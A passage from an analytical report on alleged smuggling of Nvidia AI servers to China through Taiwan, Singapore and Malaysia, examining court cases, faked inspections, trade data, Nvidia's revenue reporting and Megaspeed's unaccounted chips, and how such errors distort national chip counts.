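According to the sellers' paperwork, all 130 servers are in Taiwan. At eight chips each, that is 1,040 chips, of which 592 belong in China's count if the charges are accurate. If Indonesian customs recorded the 50 servers routed through Indonesia as imports, someone who added Indonesian trade data to the sellers' lists would count 400 chips twice and still put none of them in China. The invoices may also be unreliable, because prosecutors allege that the electronics executive issued four false ones to hide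 where the money went.

Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, whom they describe as the key figure. Bloomberg could not reach him after his detention in July, according to The Next Web. Nvidia, which is not accused of wrongdoing, told the Associated Press that it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Nvidia has also cut more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist. Super Micro said its cooperation with investigators led to the arrests of its two former employees. In November, foreign media reported that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about it, according to SETN's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026).

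### Copied serial numbers

Reports of faked inspections predate both cases. In late 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that some customers had duplicated the serial numbers of servers bought from Super Micro and attached them to other servers. OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China* attributes this report to a person close to Super Micro. Five people involved in smuggling also told The Information that they had so far evaded detection in Super Micro's recent inspections.

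The US Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up in* describes a push for Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia as part of the response. Nvidia replied that it insisted on compliance with export controls and that grey-market resales would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, cited the duplicated numbers in testimony in 2025.

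The press report relies on anonymous sources, which are weaker evidence than a criminal charge and much weaker than a plea, but Sun's plea and the recording from December 2025 make it easier to believe. It describes putting another server's number on a working server. This is harder to detect than using a dummy, because the server starts up normally, has real chips inside and matches the sales list.

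### What an old inspection certificate is worth

If the indictment is accurate, a report that inspectors saw 2,107 servers in Southeast Asia in August 2025 would be no evidence of where the chips were. An auditor compiling a baseline inventory in 2028 might still trust that report more than an invoice, because it records an in-person inspection.

The value of a passed inspection depends on how often diverters pass compared with honest buyers. If one buyer in ten diverts its servers and 95% of honest buyers pass, a buyer that passes has about a 1% chance of being a diverter when only 10% of diverters pass, and almost a 9% chance when 80% do. The inspection is very informative in the first case but barely lowers the original 10% chance in the second. Nobody knows what share of diverters actually pass, because the most successful deceptions don't end up in court.

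Even when everyone is honest, the timing of a check limits what a certificate can show. The visit to Chief Telecom happened before delivery, so at best it could have shown that Flying Tiger had space for 130 servers. The two inspections of Company-1 came after delivery and could have shown where the servers were on those days, but not whether they stayed there.

Auditors normally gain confidence when several documents agree. The purchase orders, end-user statements, leases and audit report in Company-1's file would probably agree very well because the same few people allegedly had a hand in all of them, so together they would provide about as much evidence as one document. Unless somebody destroys the dummy servers, a later inventory that relies on labels might also count them as working servers.

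A sensible rule would be to give an old inspection certificate no more weight than the buyer's own word, unless the file shows who chose the date, who picked the machines to examine and whether any of them were running. Evidence from organizations with no stake in the sale, such as a bank or an electricity company, would count for more.

### Checks that are harder to fool

An unannounced visit takes away the time needed for staging. In the December recording, the stickers were moved the day before the officials came, and putting thousands of replicas in a warehouse takes longer than a night. Surprise wouldn't have been enough by itself in December, however, because dummies from August were already available. It also works only if the date stays secret, but inspectors abroad usually need the host government's cooperation. A seller's sales staff may have a reason to warn the customer, so they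 shouldn't know the date or choose the inspector.

Switching on a few servers would have exposed the dummies. If a fraction *f* of the servers are fake and the inspector tests *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 10% fakes, 29 tests give a 95% chance. If all 2,107 were dummies, a single test would have been enough. However, the inspector has to be the one who picks the servers, and boxed servers need a power supply before anyone can test them.

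Electricity use is a useful check on its own. A server with eight of these chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts or more under load, so 130 such servers need well over a megawatt. A visitor to Chief Telecom might have stopped the sale by asking an engineer about the power supply to Flying Tiger's space. Utility bills also allow checks to continue after a visit. But they can't be used to identify particular chips, and a site full of other computers would also use a lot of power.

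An inspector can detect copied labels by having each chip prove its identity. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and keeps a list that matches serial numbers to public keys. During the visit, the inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key listed for the serial number on the label. A dummy can't produce a signature, and a working server with a copied label produces one that doesn't match. The random number is new each time, so a recorded answer can't be reused. The signature proves that a particular chip exists and works, but it proves that the chip is in the room only if the inspector connects to it directly. Proposed location checks, which time a chip's reply over a network, are meant to verify its location remotely.

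Comparing serial numbers across sites helps with older hardware too. A combined list can show that the same number appears in two buildings, which a single inspection can't. Visiting all of a buyer's sites on the same day makes it harder for the buyer to show the same machines twice. The serial numbers inside a machine are more useful than the one on the case, because the server maker's records show which boards went into which chassis. If someone has copied only the outer label, the boards inside won't match those records.

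The comparison fails if the original server is somewhere inspectors don't go, because its number then appears only once in the combined list, from the copy. Reading the board numbers would still show that the copy is a different machine, but not where the original had gone.

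## Transshipment through Singapore and Malaysia

A diverted server usually crosses several borders, and each customs service records only what the shipper declared. The seller may bill a buyer in one country, the carrier may unload the server in another, and the server may finally run in a third. These countries often differ in lawful trade too, so a mismatch is weak evidence of smuggling.

### Billing, delivery and use

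Large companies often have one office that pays for equipment going to many countries. The billing country is the country where that office is located. The billing country appears in the seller's accounts and sometimes in its published revenue figures, but not in trade statistics, which record goods crossing borders.

When a server arrives in a country, the importer files a customs entry and the country's statisticians count the server as an import. The exporting country lists the same server under the last destination the exporter declared. Goods that only change ships or planes in a transit country normally don't appear in its import figures. If a company clears them through customs there and then sends them abroad, they appear as both imports and re-exports, and an auditor has to subtract the re-exports from the imports.

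No trade statistic records the country of use, where the server runs. That information is required for a baseline inventory, and the billing and delivery countries are only substitutes for it.

### Nvidia's Singapore revenue

Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue in the quarter ending October 2024 to Singapore, but delivered very little there. The Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia's explanation that "shipments to Singapore were insignificant". Tan See Leng, then the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that goods physically shipped into Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025). Most of these goods went to large enterprises and the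 Singapore government, according to the ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025).

Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $35.1 billion, so it billed about $7.7 billion to Singapore and delivered less than $350 million worth of goods there. If all the goods had been H100s at $25,000 each, a count based on billing would have put about 300,000 chips in Singapore, and a count based on deliveries at most 14,000. The real numbers were lower, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and gaming cards. But even an "insignificant" share of Nvidia's sales could include nearly as many chips as were involved in all the American prosecutions apart from the Super Micro case.

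Singapore still accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, or $10.2 billion, in the quarter ending July 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*). Nvidia said in its filing for that quarter that US-based customers had placed over 99% of the orders for export-controlled data-centre chips and servers billed to Singapore.

The 99% figure does not rule out smuggling through Singapore. If "customer" means the company that buys directly from Nvidia, Dell is a US-based customer. A Dell server that a shell buyer in Singapore later obtained would then count toward the 99%, as long as Nvidia had sent Dell's bill to Singapore.

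Singapore disappeared from the table in the next quarter, when Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters and restated earlier periods to match. Nvidia said that billing locations often reflected centralised invoicing, while the products almost always went elsewhere. The new method doesn't show deliveries either, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location.

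The restatement reassigned large sums from one country to another, though no chips moved. For the six months to July 2025, the United States' figure was about $44.5 billion under the old method and $58.6 billion under the new one. China's figure for the nine months to October 2024 rose from roughly $12 billion, the number an opposition MP quoted in Singapore's parliament, to $17.2 billion. Some of China's increase presumably comes from Chinese companies that received their bills elsewhere. The increase is not a measure of smuggling, because it includes products that needed no licence and equipment that Chinese companies run abroad.

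Taiwan is now the hardest line in the table to interpret, because many of the companies that build servers for others have their headquarters there. In *Segment Information*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers based in the United States and Europe. Taiwanese customers accounted for $42.3 billion of total revenue, so up to about $10 billion of hardware went to end customers whose location the table doesn't give.

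Rogelberg notes that the change to the table came shortly after Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under US investigation. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told her that it was impossible to tell from public information whether the two were connected. Neither version of the table recorded where the hardware went, so the motive for the change matters little for counting chips.

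### The Singapore fraud cases

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip. On 26 February 2025 officers carried out raids, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of Aperia International, a Singaporean technology company, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. The third man, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

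K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said at a press conference on 3 March that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He did not know how many servers there were or whether they had stayed in Malaysia. He said they "may contain Nvidia chips", and that Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information because it had "no visibility beyond our borders".

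On 2 April 2026, the Singapore Police Force announced that Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, faced one count of conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell's Singapore branch (*Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). By then the police had investigated 22 people and companies.

The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), published on 1 July, sets out further charges against all four people and the first charges against companies, namely Luxuriate Your Life and three companies in the Aperia group. The charges allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Lim and Woon told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Wei, Lim and Woon each face eight such counts.

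Li allegedly told Super Micro a different story in November 2023, claiming that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. A supplier would find this harder to disprove, because a leasing company has a reason to own far more servers than it needs for itself.

The sums in the police statement are in Singapore dollars (about 1.3 to the US dollar) and refer to the defendants' money, not the price of the servers. Wei allegedly bought a bungalow for about S$55 million, including S$38 million from crime. The police have barred its sale and seized another S$1 million from bank accounts. Adding the personal bank deposits in the charges brings the alleged criminal proceeds to about S$43 million, or US$33 million. Nobody can work out the number of servers from this total without knowing the defendants' profit on each one.

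The first count of servers became public on 13 November 2026, when prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that he was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and Shi faces one charge for each transaction. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) places the purchases between May 2024 and February 2025 and values them at more than US$100 million.

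Shi is accused of money laundering. Prosecutors allege that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud on its suppliers and that he had reasonable grounds to believe this. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), he is accused of consenting to offences by the two companies. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison.

At eight chips each, 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips. The actual number is probably lower, because US$100 million spread over 917 servers is about $109,000 each, less than half the average in the 750-server order or the Super Micro indictment. Some of the servers may have held older chips, fewer chips or no AI chips at all. At $227,000 each, the average in the 750-server order, US$100 million would have bought about 440 servers, holding about 3,500 chips. Until prosecutors publish the models, an auditor could reasonably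 use 3,500 to 7,300 chips as a working range, but not as a finding.

The 917 servers also shouldn't be added to whatever number emerges from the fraud charges against Aperia, because they are presumably some of the same machines. Adding up every transaction in the case would count them twice, once when Dell or Super Micro sold them and again when Aperia did.

In all, five people and six companies face charges, and AsiaOne's tally includes no convictions. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

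### Why Singapore charged fraud

Singapore has no law requiring it to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers UN Security Council measures and items on lists that groups of countries have agreed on, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use technology, but not the American chip rules. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told parliament that some 200 countries could each issue their own export rules, and that Singapore was not obliged to enforce them all.

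Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are. Shanmugam defined fraud as making false statements to get someone to do something they otherwise would not have done. Dell, Super Micro and Asus had to follow American rules, so they asked who would use the servers, and a truthful answer might have stopped the sale. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the most serious American charges in the Houston case.

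Prosecutors therefore have less to prove than their American counterparts. They must show that the defendants said Aperia would be the end user and that this was false, but they don't have to show that any server reached China. A conviction would be solid evidence that the end-user statements in the suppliers' files are false, and would justify removing the servers from any list of hardware operating at Aperia. An auditor still wouldn't know from the conviction which country to count them in.

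False customs declarations might have filled that gap. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that customs documents may have given the wrong final destination, which would mean that the companies had deceived Singapore's agencies. The fraud charges the police described in July 2026 concern statements to suppliers instead. The police would need to know the true destination to prove that a declared one was false, and the evidence of the true destination is abroad.

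The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement of 12 November, says Super Micro gave the police "limited cooperation". Singaporean officials first asked American authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but by November 2026 they had received little. This is only the ministry's account. In the Taiwanese case described earlier, Super Micro said its cooperation had led to arrests.

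Relations between Singapore and the United States may be improving. On 24 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the two governments were working together on chip export enforcement (Wong, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Exchanging Super Micro's serial-number lists and Singapore's export declarations would help an auditor more than another fraud conviction, because the two sets of records together could show which machines left for Malaysia and when.

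### Malaysia's inquiry and permit rule

Malaysian police opened their own investigation in April 2025, but it did not become public until 14 November 2026, when the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, announced it in answer to a reporter's question. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), the police are looking at whether Malaysia has served as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part. They are working under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 with customs, the central bank and the tax authority. The trade ministry (MITI) leads the inquiry.

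Saifuddin confirmed that the police are investigating and have sent MITI updates. He declined to say whether they had found evidence for the allegations, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had gone further the day before. AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports that he said there was no indication of anyone exporting chips linked to the Megaspeed affair from Malaysia. He added that Malaysia had received no formal request about the affair from Singapore or the United States. But Saifuddin said that the United States had raised a complaint through MITI, and Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information. These statements can all be true if the complaint was not a formal request and Singapore's question concerned the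 Aperia servers. It is still unclear how much information the three governments have shared.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit from its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) to export, re-export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips, but not to import them. MITI said in November 2026 that it was still working with customs to find out whether any chips had been re-exported.

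The permit rule should make later counts somewhat more accurate, because a company that applies for a permit leaves a record of what it is sending and where. A company that doesn't apply is breaking Malaysian law as well as American law, so Malaysian prosecutors can bring a case without having to enforce US rules. The United States has since tightened its restrictions on chips going to Malaysia and its neighbours, as CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explains.

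Most of the shipments in the known cases took place before the permit rule began in July 2025. Aperia's alleged false statements ended in February 2025, and the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment had allegedly left for China by mid-May. Companies could then send AI servers out of Malaysia without this permit, so permit files can't show whether any chips left in those months. Anwar's statement that there is "no indication" of exports is therefore hard to weigh. It would be fairly strong evidence if officials had visited the data centres and found the servers running, but much weaker if they had only checked export paperwork.

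Because imports need no permit, Malaysia also lacks a licensing record of the AI chips that have come in. Even if MITI knows exactly how many chips have left with permits since July 2025, it may be unable to calculate how many remain, because it has no reliable starting figure.

### One server and three national counts

Suppose a Singaporean company buys a server with eight H100s from an American maker. It receives the bill in Singapore and has the server flown from the factory straight to a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur. A month later a freight firm takes it to Shenzhen and declares it as electrical parts. The records would look like this:

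| Country | Chips by billing address | Customs data | Chips actually there | Error in a count from customs data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8 | No entry | 0 | None |
| Malaysia | 0 | Import of a server; export of "electrical parts" | 0 | 8 too high |
| China | 0 | Import of "electrical parts" | 8 | 8 too low |

Suppose an eight-chip server is billed to a company in Singapore, shipped to Malaysia and then smuggled into China. An auditor who uses customs data will count the chips in Malaysia, so Singapore's count will be right but Malaysia's will be eight too high. An auditor who uses billing addresses will count them in Singapore, making that count eight too high, while Malaysia's will be right by luck. An auditor who uses billing addresses for some sales and customs data for others may count the same server in both countries, recording sixteen chips instead of eight. China's count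 is eight too low in every case.

The route through Singapore in the Aperia case complicates counts based on trade data. The Ministry of Home Affairs describes the servers in its wider investigation as going through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". If the servers were only moved between planes, Singapore's import figures would probably leave them out. If a company cleared them through customs first, they would appear as an import and a re-export, and a count that used imports alone would wrongly include them in Singapore's stock. The American export declaration might name either country as the destination, depending on what the buyer told the seller.

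Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal some of these errors. If American data show servers going to Singapore but Singapore records no matching imports, the servers probably went elsewhere. Comparing Malaysia's exports with China's imports shows no discrepancy when the freight firm gives both customs services the same false description. Gaps are also common in legitimate trade, because countries treat transit goods differently and record shipments at different times.

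Prices are another clue. A server with eight H100s costs more than $200,000, far more than an ordinary one, so even a few shipped from Malaysia to China as "computers" would stand out under a general tariff code. Some smugglers may well have declared the servers openly. China doesn't ban H100 imports, and Malaysia required no permit before July 2025, so the main reason to lie was to avoid detection by American investigators. This check would fail if smugglers understated the value.

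The server's final location is known in the example but not in the Aperia case. If all 917 servers held eight chips, went to Malaysia and stayed there, Malaysia's count should include 7,336 chips, but if they all went on to China, it should include none. The charges against Shi identify the buyers but don't establish where the servers ended up, and splitting the chips evenly between the two countries would almost certainly give the wrong figure for both. An auditor would do better to list them separately as chips last reported on the way to Malaysia, and to give both countries' totals as ranges until somebody finds the servers.

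## Megaspeed and the attempt to count its chips afterwards

Nobody has said publicly where the Aperia servers ended up. Investigators have looked much harder for the hardware of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years. Journalists added up its imports, Nvidia sent staff to its data centres, and three governments opened inquiries, but about 50,000 chips are still unaccounted for.

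Megaspeed rents out computing power, mostly from data centres in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Megaspeed leases Nvidia hardware to Alibaba at many of its sites, and such leasing is generally lawful. American investigators want to know whether Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence, and whether it is in practice a Chinese company, which could make even its purchases a violation. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, while C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Of the two possible violations, only sending chips to China would change a count of chips by location.

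Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. As of 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The public evidence consists of official statements, trade records and press reports.

### The missing 50,000

In December 2025, Bloomberg compared the number of chips Megaspeed had imported with the number Nvidia had found at its sites. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, from its launch in 2023 to November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's summary of the investigation, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Nvidia's staff had visited the sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about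 86,000 chips, according to a passage from the Bloomberg article quoted by Epoch AI. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

Epoch AI converts the missing chips to about 111,000 H100e, the second-largest entry in its list of alleged diversions after the Super Micro case. Its model includes the possibility that none of the chips reached China. Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed and Company-1 in the Super Micro indictment are different companies, so the two entries probably don't count the same chips.

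A single total doesn't show which chips are missing. Thairath Online reports that more than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, which would mean at least 68,000. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. If they saw 5,000, the other 81,000 chips they catalogued were older models, but the customs records would show fewer than 68,000 older chips.

Either the customs data missed some imports, or "more than half" refers to the value of the hardware. Half of $4.6 billion would buy about 51,000 Blackwells at $45,000 each, roughly the price per chip in a November 2025 shipment. The other 85,000 chips would then have cost about $27,000 each, which is realistic for the older Hoppers. If "more than half" does refer to value, Nvidia would have found nearly all the Hoppers, and about 46,000 of the 50,000 missing chips would be Blackwells.

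Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), a later summary of Bloomberg's reporting from November 2026, instead describes the gap as a shortfall in the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. Server makers could correct an undercount of sales by sending their invoices, but invoices wouldn't help if Nvidia's staff had visited the buildings and not found the machines. The passage Epoch AI quotes describes an inventory of servers and racks, so the machines were probably missing from the sites.

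### Where the chips could be

Several explanations fit the gap, and most of them are innocent.

| Explanation | Where the chips would be | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Other sites | In data centres that Nvidia didn't visit | Leases and electricity bills, followed by a visit |
| Storage | In warehouses | Open crates, with serial numbers that match the sellers' lists |
| Timing | At Megaspeed's sites, but delivered after the visits | The dates of the visits and deliveries |
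| Counting units | Nowhere, because the gap is an arithmetical mistake | The method each side used to convert racks and servers into chips |
| Lawful resale | With another company, perhaps in another country | The invoice and the new owner's asset register |
| Diversion | In China | Freight records, bank transfers, or matching serial numbers in China |

Timing could explain about a third of the gap. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a later Blackwell model, in November 2025. In the middle of that month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. If those checks took place before the GB300s arrived, about 32,000 chips remain unexplained.

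The missing chips could also plausibly be in storage. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for Southeast Asia was due to begin (the Trump administration later scrapped it). A company that buys in a hurry may well end up with more hardware than data-centre space. An Nvidia official said that Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the amount in storage matched the number outstanding. However, by December most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months, and even without the November shipment, the missing ones would be worth well over $1 billion, which is a lot of hardware to leave unused for that long.

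Nvidia's wording became more cautious in mid-December, when it said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again. If that meant 95% of 136,000 chips, 6,800 would still be missing.

The explanation that the chips were running at other sites is easier to test, because 50,000 chips would draw at least 60 megawatts and an electricity company would know about a customer of that size. The data centres that Nvidia described to Washington don't match the ones in Megaspeed's public account, so one of the lists may well leave out some sites. But the mismatch also casts doubt on Nvidia's count of 86,000 chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware, though they might have known the tenant by another name. Nvidia declined to comment. If the eight operators hosted equal shares, these two would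 account for about 21,500 of the chips.

A mix-up over units looks unlikely, though one could easily happen because a GB300 module contains two AI chips and a full rack contains 72. The imports cost an average of about $34,000 per chip, between the usual prices of a Hopper and a Blackwell, so the customs figure probably counts individual chips correctly. Nvidia's staff saw so few Blackwells that even counting each pair as one would have missed only a few thousand chips.

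There is no public evidence of a large lawful resale. There is some circumstantial evidence of Blackwells in China near people connected with Megaspeed. Bloomberg found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia and advertised jobs near a Shanghai site for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2024 investor presentation written in Mandarin, Megaspeed boasted of a very large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (November 2026) reported on filings that place Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre tied to Megaspeed's founder.

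The New York Times has separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to the founder, Alice Huang. At eight chips each, they would hold about 3,200 chips, or 6% of the gap. Matching serial numbers would show that the servers in Shanghai are ones that Megaspeed imported into Southeast Asia, but nothing published so far shows this.

### Inquiries in three countries

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) posted on 17 November. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) dates the statement to 16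 November.

Singapore had been investigating on its own since February 2025. Its Ministry of Home Affairs said in its statement of 12 November 2026 that the police and customs suspected false declarations about server purchases by several companies, including Megaspeed. Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers carried out a voluntary check at Megaspeed. The police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, the same day and impounded her passport.

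Neither government has said how many chips the officers saw on that visit. The officers may not have seen any, because Megaspeed's registered office is in a Singapore office tower and its servers were abroad.

The Singaporean police tried to find out whether servers exported to Malaysia had then been sent elsewhere, but they received little of the help they requested from abroad. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Their inquiries into the company and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since February 2025.

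The US Justice Department took over the lead after the June 2025 check. The joint statement presents this as a normal next step. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, describes a less orderly process, which Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) summarises. According to Public Trust Tracker, the newspaper's sources said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler of BIS, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department at the Justice Department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". If the inquiry did stall, it did so during the months when recently delivered chips would have been easiest to find.

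The "no sell" decision did not stop deliveries either. The GB300s, worth about $787 million, reached Malaysia five months later, in November 2025. That same month Nvidia told Bloomberg it had asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and had been told it did not. A year later a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and that the US government had since let Nvidia send only parts and replacement components. Both statements can be true if Nvidia imposed the ban voluntarily, but they don't explain the GB300s. A server maker may have delivered hardware it had bought from Nvidia before the ban.

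Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, was split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted. Any count of national chip stocks depends on whether that is correct, because chips recorded as exports to Southeast Asia would be assigned to the wrong country if they had been moved to China.

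The next day Malaysia's trade ministry said that its check for re-exported chips covered SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) adds that the ministry had never cleared either company. In December 2025 the ministry had said there was no clear evidence of violations so far. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports that the ministry added "if any" when it mentioned chips brought into Malaysia. This is strange, because Malaysian customs records are one of the two sources for the 136,000. Malaysia's export-permit files may not help either, because most of the Blackwells arrived before July 2025.

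On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, SpeedMatrix and five other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. BIS did not state in the rule that diversion took place, so the rule does not justify moving any chips from Malaysia's count to China's.

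### What the company's contracts add

Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 1 December 2026 on Megaspeed's internal records. The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which total about $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the known imports. The approvals include equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans. Some of the deals overlap, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead. The records do not show any hardware reaching China or name the end users of the computing power.

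Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, was a frequent customer of Megaspeed. In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 "computing modules" and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both deposits come to about $3.45 million per unit, far too much for an eight-chip server, so the units are probably racks of 72 chips. The 615 modules would then hold 44,280 chips, but counting them as eight-chip servers would give only 4,920. The 440 systems would hold another 31,680 chips, unless they replaced some of the 615 modules, which is possible because both entries amend the same supply deal.

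The deal with Apex is for remote use of the chips and runs until March 2028. It gives Megaspeed a good commercial reason to have kept its Blackwells in Southeast Asia, but makes it harder to understand why so few were installed when Nvidia's staff visited. BIS blacklisted Apex along with Megaspeed. Alibaba has said Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules.

Another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by 28 February 2026. A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second. The total suggests 249 racks, or 17,928 chips, because it is exactly 249 times the 180 petaflops that a 72-chip GB300 rack supplies at 16-bit precision. Converting petaflops into chips normally takes more guesswork, since a chip's speed depends on the precision of the calculation.

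The records also contain an $804 million order for GB300s from an American supplier with ownership ties to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The supplier is probably Aivres, one of the Chinese-owned companies in California described earlier. Epoch AI lists Aivres as a Megaspeed supplier on the basis of press reports. Divided among 17,928 chips, the order comes to about $44,850 per chip, compared with about $44,860 per chip for the imports of November 2025.

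The supply order, the customs entries and the computing agreement therefore very likely describe the same hardware. The agreement covers 17,928 chips and the trade records show 17,544. The other 384, about 2%, may have arrived in another month. This match is an inference from prices and capacities, and it doesn't show where the chips are now. But contracts and customs data can evidently agree closely when both are available, so the import figure in the subtraction is probably sound. The uncertainty is mostly about what happened to the chips after they cleared customs.

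### A census after two years

Megaspeed responded to the publicity on 12 November 2026. It said it took its obligations under US export law "extremely seriously", had cooperated with American inspections, and had hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently check its compliance. It had not published any results by early December.

The census would be much more useful if the lawyers started with lists of serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers rather than Megaspeed's own asset register. A check against the register would miss any chip that somebody removed from both the building and the register. Finding 136,000 chips with matching serial numbers would close the gap, while finding 86,000 would leave resale and diversion as the main explanations. Counting labels would be no more convincing than the inspections in the Super Micro case, so the lawyers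 would also need to see a random sample of machines running.

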